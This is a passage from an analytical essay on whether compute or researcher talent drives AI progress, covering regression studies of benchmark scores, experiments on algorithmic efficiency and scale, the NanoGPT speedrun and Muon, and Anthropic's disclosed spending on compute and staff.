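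Greenblatt anticipates this objection and illustrates it with wheat, where a hundredth of the usual water ruins the crop but a hundred times as much hardly helps. He replies that the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet in 2012, so today's mix can't be a narrow point of balance between too little labour and too little compute. He also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans and whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. These aliens could argue that better researchers wouldn't help them much, but they would be wrong, because humans are such researchers. This suggests we should be wary of making the same argument about ourselves.

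Both points have answers. Experiments have become larger as the supply of chips has grown, so the number of experiments per researcher has changed far less than the amount of compute. The aliens could also check whether their chips are in use. If they lacked labour, the chips would sit idle for lack of ideas and code, and nobody would be asking for more. A human company can make the same check, and if its researchers are waiting for chips, its situation is different from the aliens'.

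The comparison also combines the number of researchers, their speed and their quality, which a company can't buy in the same way. It can hire more people, but not people who think 50 times faster. Greenblatt believes that AI companies can't get much better employees by paying more, either. If he is right, spending more on talent could be a poor use of money even if talent is enormously valuable. Meta's offers of hundreds of millions of dollars suggest that it disagreed with him about what higher pay can achieve.

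### Whether the formula is wrong

The formula adds researchers together as if they were interchangeable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that models like this imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible. His own model divides research into many tasks, and a worker who can't do a task at all contributes nothing to it, however many copies of that worker there are.

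He sets the elasticity between tasks at 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. He took these figures from earlier models of economic growth, and he reads Whitfill and Wu's results as covering everything from perfect complements to substitutes. Compute in his model means the inference compute that runs AI researchers. He leaves out experiment compute, so his figure isn't a new estimate of how experiments and researchers trade off. He also treats the human researchers as identical, but his objection applies to ordinary hiring too. If nobody at a company can keep a very large training run stable, it won't help to double the number of chips or of people who lack that skill.

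The formula also leaves out time. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many Radfords couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. A company that hires very fast should therefore expect less progress than the formula predicts.

Companies also use inputs beyond their own labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill note that OpenAI often draws on academic research, which doesn't appear in figures for its staff and chips. Labour and compute can also be hard to separate, even where records are good. The best data Epoch AI found on software research came from the chess program Stockfish. Epoch AI measured research effort there by the number of tests run on proposed changes, and every test needs both a person's idea and computer time.

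The weights are as uncertain as the elasticity, and they matter more for a company's next purchase. Ho and Whitfill set the weight on compute equal to its share of research spending, which they estimate at about two-thirds. With an elasticity of 1, ten times the chips would then raise research effort 4.6 times, and ten times the staff only 2.2 times. These figures don't show that a company should favor chips, because the share of spending equals the weight only if companies already divide their money so that the last dollar spent on chips adds as much as the last dollar spent on staff. In that case, neither input is limiting. Whitfill and Wu's regressions rest on the same assumption, so they can't show that a company has too few chips or too few good researchers, even if their elasticities are right.

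Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data, so they propose experiments. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each discovers. Because chance would decide who got more chips, the results would avoid the confounding in company data. Another would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can manage with far less compute. But only a few organisations have enough chips to run that test at the scale of a frontier model.

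## Statistical studies of why some models score higher than others

Because few organisations can run experiments at frontier scale, most researchers study models that already exist. They collect each model's benchmark score, training compute, release date and developer, then use regression to estimate how much of the difference in scores is associated with each of the other three factors. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* did this for about a hundred image-recognition models and found that every nine months, better algorithms contributed as much as a doubling of compute.

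A study like this can't explain gaps between companies if it treats them all alike. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho admits that one of his papers assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the paper's estimated rate of progress up to nine times too high. Mertens and colleagues, whose figures for companies A and B appear in the opening example, avoid the assumption by estimating a separate effect for each large developer.

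### The regression

Their equation is

Y = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Y is the log-odds of a model's score on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for lucky guesses. C is training compute. Few developers publish it, so Mertens and colleagues estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) times the number of tokens (short pieces of training text). The slope β is 0.79, the amount Y rises with each tenfold increase in compute.

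The next term, δ, stands for shared progress. It has one value for each of three release periods and measures improvement since the first, October 2022 to September 2023. The developer effect, ν, is the same for every model from a given company. Mertens and colleagues estimate it for ten companies and compare them with a group of small developers. The residual, ε, is what the other terms leave unexplained for a single model, and β₀ is a constant.

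The form of the equation comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), which treats families of models as differing only in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities. Every effect can therefore be expressed as a multiple of compute. An effect of 0.79 is equivalent to using ten times the compute, and an effect of size e is equivalent to using 10^(e/0.79) times the compute.

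| Difference | Equivalent in compute | Log-odds | Score of a model that would otherwise get 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek compared with small developers | 2.3× | 0.28 | 57% |
| Shared progress, first to last period | 7.5× | 0.69 | 67% |
| 90th compared with 10th percentile, same developer | 41× | 1.27 | 78% |
| Microsoft compared with small developers | 60.5× | 1.41 | 80% |
| Growth in the top model's compute | 5,000× | 2.92 | 95% |

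The factor for compute growth is 83 times Microsoft's factor, but its effect on the score in log-odds is only about twice as large. Mertens and colleagues say that growth in compute dominates the other influences. That fairly describes the whole period, but at any one date a company can't buy 5,000 times as much compute as its rivals, so an efficiency advantage of even ten or twenty times would matter a great deal.

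### Why compute explains both 32% and 88%

Mertens and colleagues report two very different estimates of how much of the variation in scores compute explains. Across all 809 models, it explains 32%. Developer effects explain 14%, shared progress about 7%, and the remaining 47% is unexplained. They calculate these shares with the Shapley method, which adds the explanatory variables in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit.

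The share of variation in scores that compute explains depends on how much compute varies among the models studied. In this sample, models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. If every developer had used the same amount, compute would have explained none of the variation, even though more compute would still have helped every model.

The higher figures describe only the top-scoring model in each period. Compute accounts for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 model, in the first period and 88% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last. These shares depend on the baseline from which compute is measured. The published figures match the regression's coefficients if the baseline is about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is enough to train only a tiny model. A baseline of 10²² FLOP would give 52% and 81%.

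The change from one model to the other doesn't have this problem. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's developer effects 0.3, while the residual subtracted 1.3. On these figures, compute alone explains more than the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 scored lower than expected for an OpenAI model with that much compute.

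For small models, better methods mattered more than compute. Google's Flan UL2 scored 16.6%, and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B scored 18.0% with a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and the difference in developer effects contributed about equally to this reduction. The study therefore supports compute as the main cause of progress at the frontier, and better methods as the main reason a given level of performance takes less compute over time.

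Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard math problems, with similar results. Compute accounted for 75% of the top model's performance at the start and 73% at the end, and shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute. The gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer grew to 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics. This is a useful check, but both benchmarks consist of short questions with definite answers, so they provide little evidence about the long tasks on which companies now compete.

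### The frontier in the data

Mertens and colleagues measure the 5,000-fold growth in compute from Llama 2 70B, the best model in their sample, but this is the wrong starting point because that model was well below the actual frontier. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023, several months before Llama 2. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 26 times as much as Llama 2 70B.

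The end point is also doubtful. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4.5's parameter count, and outside experts cited by Fortune (2025) could only guess that it was 4 or 5 trillion. For leading closed models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from LifeArchitect, a website run by Alan D. Thompson. He estimates the parameter count, then multiplies it by a token-to-parameter ratio to get a first estimate of the training data. Compute depends on parameters times tokens, so if his parameter count is double the true number, the compute estimate will be four times too high.

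The resulting figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Even the largest of these clusters, running at full speed for the longest time, would have reached only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the total would be 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes the study's figure 7 to 32 times higher.

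With the slope unchanged, the lower figures mean that compute explains roughly 70% to 90% of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, rather than more than 100%. Much of GPT-4.5's supposed inefficiency also disappears. Measured from GPT-4, compute grew only 6-fold to 27-fold, which corresponds to a gain of 0.6 to 1.1 in log-odds. After this correction, the claim that compute drives frontier progress still holds for the comparison Mertens and colleagues made, but their data can't show whether it holds for the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

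Another version of the analysis excludes the closed models whose compute is guesswork. The top model is then DeepSeek-V3, which scored 73.2%, and compute again makes the largest contribution, 1.5 in log-odds. But the table gives a total rise of 2.5, while its parts add up to 1.2 and the actual rise in the score is 1.8, so the table contains at least one mistake.

The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 seems wrong as well. Mertens and colleagues use about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would place it among the larger models on Epoch AI's list, but the list doesn't include it. Their figure matches a calculation that counts all 671 billion of the model's parameters over its 14.8 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only part of the network, about 37 billion parameters. Training compute depends on these active parameters, and counting only them gives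 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighteenth of the study's figure.

That is only about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. At the study's slope, the extra compute explains 0.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds, and the rest must come from better methods, better data or help from stronger models. The correction would also raise DeepSeek's developer effect, by an amount that depends on its other models in the sample.

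### Whether developer effects measure skill

The ranking of developers is surprising even without these errors. Microsoft and Nvidia rank highest of the ten, each around 60 times as efficient as small developers, yet neither produced the leading general model in these years. DeepSeek ranks last.

Only 122 of the 809 models come from the ten named developers, and the estimates for the closed laboratories are very imprecise. OpenAI's estimated effect is equivalent to using about ten times as much compute, but even if we treat the slope as exact, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fifth of small developers' efficiency to about 550 times it. The effects for Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek aren't statistically significant either. We therefore can't tell from these estimates whether OpenAI's researchers are better than DeepSeek's.

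The order also changes with model size. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have the highest effects, and Nvidia falls far behind the other nine. That sample has only 61 models, so the exact order means little. Still, a company that is very good at making small models efficient is not necessarily good at training large ones, and a single number per company does not show the difference.

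The slope is also flatter among these larger models, where a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 1.10 among the smaller half. If 0.47 is right, shared progress among the larger models was equivalent to about a 50-fold increase in compute instead of 7.5-fold, and efficiency matters much more in competition between leading companies than the headline results suggest. However, exaggerated compute figures for the largest models would also make the slope look too flat.

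Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope changed over time and found no significant difference. The test matters because some new methods help large models more than small ones, which a regression with a single slope can't capture. Their estimates for the later periods were slightly higher, but too uncertain to show whether the slope had changed.

A fixed developer effect does not capture changes within a company over time. If a laboratory makes a breakthrough halfway through the sample period, part of the benefit ends up in the residual. Differences between fine-tuned versions of the same model also end up there. The 211 base models in the data appear in 770 entries on the leaderboard that Mertens and colleagues used, and each version without its own token count is listed with the same compute as its base model. Much of the 47% residual may therefore reflect differences in fine-tuning,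 which takes skill but is a small part of what a frontier laboratory does.

Shared progress may also have been uneven. The 7.5-fold figure averages about 3.5-fold a year between the first and last periods, close to three estimates that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists, with halving times of six to eight months. But the coefficient is 0.70 for the middle period and 0.69 for the last, so all the measured progress came between the first two periods. The standard errors are too large to show that shared progress stopped. If it did slow down because companies kept more of their methods secret, laggards would find it harder to catch up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites Mertens and colleagues on this possibility, but argues that developers with less compute will still catch up in the long run unless shared progress falls to zero.

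### Compute and people outside the final training run

C covers only the compute used to train each model, not the experiments that led to its recipe. If a company uses a large stock of chips to find a better method, the benefit appears as shared progress, a developer effect or a residual, even though much of it came from compute. This overstates how much talent contributes to efficiency. As the opening section explained, good researchers also attract compute, which biases the results in the other direction. We can't tell from the regression which bias is larger, and a bigger sample wouldn't help, because the data include neither experiment compute nor the quality of staff.

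GPT-5, released after the sample ended, shows how the regression can mislead. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks despite a smaller training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI having learned to get much more out of post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten. In the regression, GPT-5's gains would appear to come from better methods rather than more compute. Yet OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute nearly doubled in 2025, to about $9 billion, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute in total.

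Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When those models are included, scale accounts for less of the progress at the frontier, though it remains the largest factor. Epoch AI also notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. At the slope Mertens and colleagues estimate, tripling compute adds only 0.4 in log-odds. The 88% share for GPT-4.5 may therefore describe the end of a period in which companies improved their models mainly by enlarging pre-training, and applying it to 2026 models would be risky.

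### Data as a separate cause

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data as a third driver of progress alongside compute and algorithms, and notes that training datasets have grown 2.5-fold a year on average. The regression has no separate term for data. The quantity of data is already part of compute, because C is proportional to the number of tokens. The quality of data can affect any of the other terms. A better public dataset raises shared progress, a company's private dataset raises its developer effect, and a dataset used for one model raises that model's residual.

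Beren Millidge thinks data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he names only two algorithmic changes from the past few years that had a massive effect. One is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The other is mid-training, an extra stage between pre-training and post-training. He notes that both depend on the right data. In his experience, better data matters far more than most other changes to model design and training.

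Ho finds this plausible. His best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. At that tenfold rate, efficiency would have improved a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart. Ho doubts that changes in design could produce such a large gain, because the two models' algorithms don't look very different. But he isn't sure that data explains the rest, since some studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data also found very fast progress.

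Distillation makes it even harder to account for the compute behind a model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. In a regression it would look about thirty times as efficient as its teacher, although it couldn't have existed without it. Synthetic data raises the same problem, and Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include that of the larger model that generated its data. Ho cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of how much synthetic data can achieve. Some of the credit for Microsoft's 60-fold advantage may therefore belong to whoever paid to train the models that produced the data.

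When developers publish enough about their training data, researchers can include it in the regression. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) did this for 92 open models. Adding the data mix and other design choices improved predictions of performance by 3% to 28% compared with using only model size and the number of tokens. Models trained on data containing 15% to 25% code had the best balance of performance between language and coding tasks. Nobody outside the leading companies can do the same analysis for frontier models, because the companies keep their data secret.

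*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website, separates the effects of data and model recipes. The experimenters trained models with different combinations of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the newest data was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, and using the newest recipe was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7.

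These models used about 80,000 times less compute than Llama 2 70B, and the experimenters warn that the result may not hold at the frontier. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. Much of the work on recipes was also meant to keep very large training runs stable, which doesn't help a tiny run. The experiment also left out post-training and synthetic data, and its ten benchmarks were fairly easy.

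The experimenters describe the gains from data and recipe as mostly independent, because a sum of the two effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap. If they multiplied, the newest data and recipe together would be equivalent to 44 times the compute, but the measured joint gain of 1.57 times a year comes to only 15 times over six years. The credit each one gets therefore depends on which we count first. For reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, there may be no way to divide the credit, because the tasks were of little use before the method existed and the method can't work without them.

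Even a clean estimate of data's effect wouldn't show whether compute or talent is the limiting input, because better data takes both. Some recent public datasets come from filters trained to predict which text would improve a model. Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that many historical improvements look like the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different data and comparing the results. That would save human labour, but every comparison would still use compute.

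## Experiments on whether new methods need large amounts of compute

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of a new method from the effect of compute better than studies of finished models can. If a method saves the same proportion of compute at every model size, a small company can discover it with a few chips and benefit as much as a large company. If the saving grows with model size, companies with more compute benefit more from the method, and a small test may not show how good it is.

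### Removing improvements one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimate by Anson Ho and others that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they swapped one component at a time for an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

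No single change made a twofold difference. Normalising the signals inside the network before each processing step instead of after it gave the largest gain, 1.87-fold. AdamW, a modern optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training), was 1.67 times as efficient as an older one. A newer way of encoding word positions gave a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule hardly mattered.

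The gains also overlap, so testing each change separately exaggerates its contribution. Multiplying the separate results for four of the changes predicts a 3.55-fold improvement, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four together, they found that the changes accounted for only a 1.33-fold improvement. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit.

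At this scale, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and mixture-of-experts designs brings the total gain to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

### Methods that work better at scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM, and fitted a scaling law to each. Reducible loss fell with compute to the power 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the improvements made since 2017 barely changed the slope. The fitted curves give these values:

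| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, LSTM | Reducible loss, transformer | Compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3.36 | 2.80 | 15× as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.88 | 2.26 | 37× as much |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.47 | 1.83 | 91× as much |

Suppose a small company trains a model with 10¹⁷ FLOP and a large one uses 10¹⁸. The large company's reducible loss is 14% lower than the small company's if both use LSTMs, and 19% lower if both use transformers. Matching the large company's transformer with an LSTM would take 24 times as much compute as matching the small company's, so switching to transformers widens the large company's effective lead from tenfold to 24-fold. A method that doubled efficiency at every scale would have left the lead at tenfold.

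The small company could still catch up by using ten times as much compute, but falling short of that would now leave it further behind. If it invents the transformer and its rival doesn't know about it, the small company would get ahead with a tenth of its rival's compute, reaching a loss of 2.26 against 2.47. A method that works better at scale favours the company with more compute only if that company also has the method.

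The study's other scale-dependent improvement was a change in how to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. Two years later DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical large training budget in 2023, this change cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

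At that budget, they estimate that replacing LSTMs with early transformers gave a 352-fold gain, while everything else they counted gave only 2.6-fold. Multiplying these by the Chinchilla correction gives a total of about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the original 22,000, and better data might explain some of the difference.

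The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips, and the largest used thousands of times less compute than the budgets to which the curves are extended. Epoch AI calls an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic. If the difference between the two exponents changed by 25% in either direction, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. An earlier abstract of the study put the total at 6,930. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

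### How fast methods improve

A 3,360-fold total gain over eleven years is about 2.1-fold a year. For models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues think the total may be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives slightly higher rates for their results, 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. By either set of rates, a company that never increased its training compute would have gained much less from new methods than one that did.

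Other estimates are higher and very uncertain. The 22,000-fold figure corresponds to about 3-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold according to Epoch AI. A later study by Ho and others found 6-fold a year in its main analysis. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. That figure includes post-training and measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Distillation makes matching easier, so the leaders probably can't expect savings as large.

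The rate also depends on what new models are compared with. If a company built the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, only larger, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but wouldn't grow at all compared with an ordinary transformer. Researchers who use an old method as the baseline can therefore mistake progress that came from buying chips for progress that came from research. But those chips would have achieved much less if nobody had invented the transformer.

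Scale may matter even more than this. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that Gundlach and colleagues gave mixture-of-experts designs a fixed twofold gain, while two other studies found gains that grow with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, so the size of the effect is still uncertain. But models also improved in the year to early 2026, when training compute grew little, and Epoch AI thinks the reason is probably better data.

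### What it took to discover past methods

A method that helps most at large scale may still take little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. A quarter needed hardly any computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these needed many chips for a short test.

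The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. This weakens one of Epoch AI's arguments for the importance of compute, which is that the companies with the most compute, OpenAI and Google, developed transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Google had far more chips than most of its competitors in 2017, but the transformer's inventors used very few of them. Google's ability to hire those people and let them explore better explains the transformer. The argument is stronger for scaling laws, because finding them requires training models of many sizes.

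Barnett counts only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failed ideas and later tests at larger scale. These omissions probably don't change the conclusion for the transformer. If its inventors had first tried fifty other ideas, using the same amount of compute on each, the total would have been about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-4's training run.

Compute for experiments may matter much more in future. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the amount used has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the median to reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. Fifty attempts of that size would use as much compute as a frontier training run did in 2025. The trend may exaggerate what researchers need, since people with more chips tend to run bigger experiments even when they don't have to. But Barnett's list excludes all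 of post-training and the secret methods of closed laboratories, which could take more compute to develop.

### The GPT-2 speed contest and Muon

Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports a starting time of 45 minutes. Contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. A post collected by Backlist (2026) claims a record of 77 seconds in June 2026, which would be 35 times as fast as the original.

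Faster chips can't explain these gains, because the hardware stays the same. But the gains don't measure algorithmic efficiency alone, since some of the tricks make better use of the chips, for example by doing arithmetic with fewer bits, without reducing the number of operations. Contestants also began with an old recipe and could add years of published improvements at once. They tuned everything for one model size and one target, so a company training a much larger model can't simply copy their choices.

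The best evidence that such work can carry over to large models is Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan developed for the contest in 2024. It rebalances each update to the network so that a few strong directions don't dominate. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, later used a modified version to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Its researchers had to adjust the size of the updates, add a mechanism that keeps parameters from growing too large, and prevent part of the network from becoming unstable. Runs lasting a few minutes were enough to show that Muon was promising, but finding and fixing its problems at scale required a large cluster.

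Optimisers may be particularly well suited to research with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared AdamW with an older optimiser at several model sizes and found that AdamW's advantage stayed about the same. If that is typical, testing an optimiser on a small model should show roughly how much it would help a large one. However, one comparison between two old optimisers can't establish that this holds for new ones.

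Many small experiments can also add up to a lot of compute. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest in which they could change only the optimiser, the starting values and a few settings. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips, or about 1.4 chip-hours per run. They reduced the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930.

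If the chips ran at 40% of full speed, the search used about 500 times as much compute as the experiments in the transformer paper. The agents were using idle chips and had little reason to save compute, so a careful human might have needed much less. But people had already tried the obvious ideas, and further progress on a well-studied problem can take a lot of compute even when each test uses very little.

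### Whether small tests predict large runs

The 2020 scaling laws show how small experiments can mislead. Later researchers traced the error in them partly to the small size of the models studied. At that size, the recommended training recipe did about as well as the correct one. It wasted a lot of compute only when companies used it to train much bigger models.

Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at low compute but hurt once compute was high enough. If that result holds at the frontier, small experiments will overstate the value of some kinds of data work. Ho and Whitfill's proposed test of whether methods transfer from small to large scale would show how common such reversals are.

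Small tests can also make a good method look useless. In reinforcement learning, a model improves only if it sometimes gets the answer right, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Forethought thinks this makes reasoning training depend strongly on scale, though it says there is no conclusive evidence. Epoch AI likewise thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues and Barnett studied pre-training, not reasoning training, so their findings may not apply to the kind of progress that has mattered most since 2024.

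Forethought argues that more compute also reduces the need for good judgement. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would then be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and researchers would easily notice it. A team with few chips has to recognise such a method while its advantage is still small, or guess that it will work on models too large for the team to train. Experiments on methods already known to work can't measure that skill, because the methods were chosen with hindsight. A team that tried reasoning training on GPT-2 in 2019 would have seen it fail and might reasonably have given up.

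## What AI developers spend on compute and on staff

Company leaders have to decide how much to spend on chips and on people before anyone knows which ideas will work at scale, and their companies' accounts show what they chose. For years outsiders had to rely on leaked figures for the leading laboratories. That changed for Anthropic on 26 October 2026, the date of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that an American company files before it sells shares to the public. A week later Anthropic added its results up to the end of September.

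### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. This covers cloud fees, data-centre rent, equipment leases and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, or at most 27% of the total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Free use of Anthropic's Claude models cost up to $640 million more. Tom's Hardware estimates that the rest, at least $5.93 billion, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic manages its chips as one pool and doesn't disclose how it allocates them.

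Anthropic's staff cost about $3.15 billion in the same six months. That is the nine-month total of $4.86 billion in Teknófilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado*, minus $1.71 billion for the third quarter. The figure includes salaries, bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and stock. Stock made up $2.2 billion of it, up from $286 million a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that headcount grew about 170% over the previous year.

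For every dollar it recorded in staff costs, Anthropic spent $2.80 on compute in the first half of the year and $5.80 in the third quarter. Its quarterly staff costs rose slightly, while its compute bill more than doubled from the average of the previous two quarters, to $9.9 billion, so the higher ratio probably doesn't mean that Anthropic came to value researchers less. About half of the compute bill, $5.0 billion, was for capacity rented at short notice, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

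The filing also corrects earlier estimates. Epoch AI used reports in The Information to estimate Anthropic's total costs for 2025 at $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion for R&D compute, $2.7 billion for inference and $2.9 billion for everything else, including staff. The revenue and operating loss in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* imply costs of $12.6 billion, or $11.1 billion without a one-off legal settlement. The press reports' compute figures, which total $6.8 billion, may have been about right. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2025, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, which would leave a plausible $2.4 billion for the last quarter. If so, the earlier estimate mostly missed costs other than compute.

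MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The table compares Epoch AI's breakdown of those accounts with the figures for Anthropic.

| | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operating costs | $17.0 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 35% | 45% | 59% |
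| Compute for serving users | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 19% | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | 29% | 27% | 15% |
| R&D compute for each dollar of staff cost | $1.90 | $3.00 | $2.50 |

All three companies spend more on R&D compute than on their entire staff, even though Anthropic's costs are more than fifty times those of the other two. The Chinese companies spend more on compute relative to staff than Anthropic does. We would expect this if compute and labour are complements, because pay in China is lower relative to the price of chips and companies couldn't easily use cheaper staff in place of chips. But Anthropic's R&D figure includes internal use of Claude, and its staff figure includes a sales force for a much bigger business, so the difference could also come from what each company's figures include.

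### Experiments and final training runs

The accounts don't show how much R&D compute goes to experiments, so Denain and Wu estimated it. They started with the number of operations in the final training run of each model that MiniMax and Z.ai released. They converted this into hours of chip time, assuming that the chips ran at 15% to 35% of their top speed in pre-training, and priced each hour at $1.50 to $3.00. They then compared the total with each company's disclosed R&D compute spending for a twelve-month period ending one quarter earlier, because companies pay for most of the work before a release.

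By this method, MiniMax spent roughly $32 million of its $141 million R&D total on final training runs, and Z.ai spent roughly $27 million of $216 million. OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion of $5 billion in 2024. MiniMax's share is the highest at 22.6%, but it depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the company's video models lowers the share to 12.2%, which is somewhat too low because the R&D total still includes video experiments.

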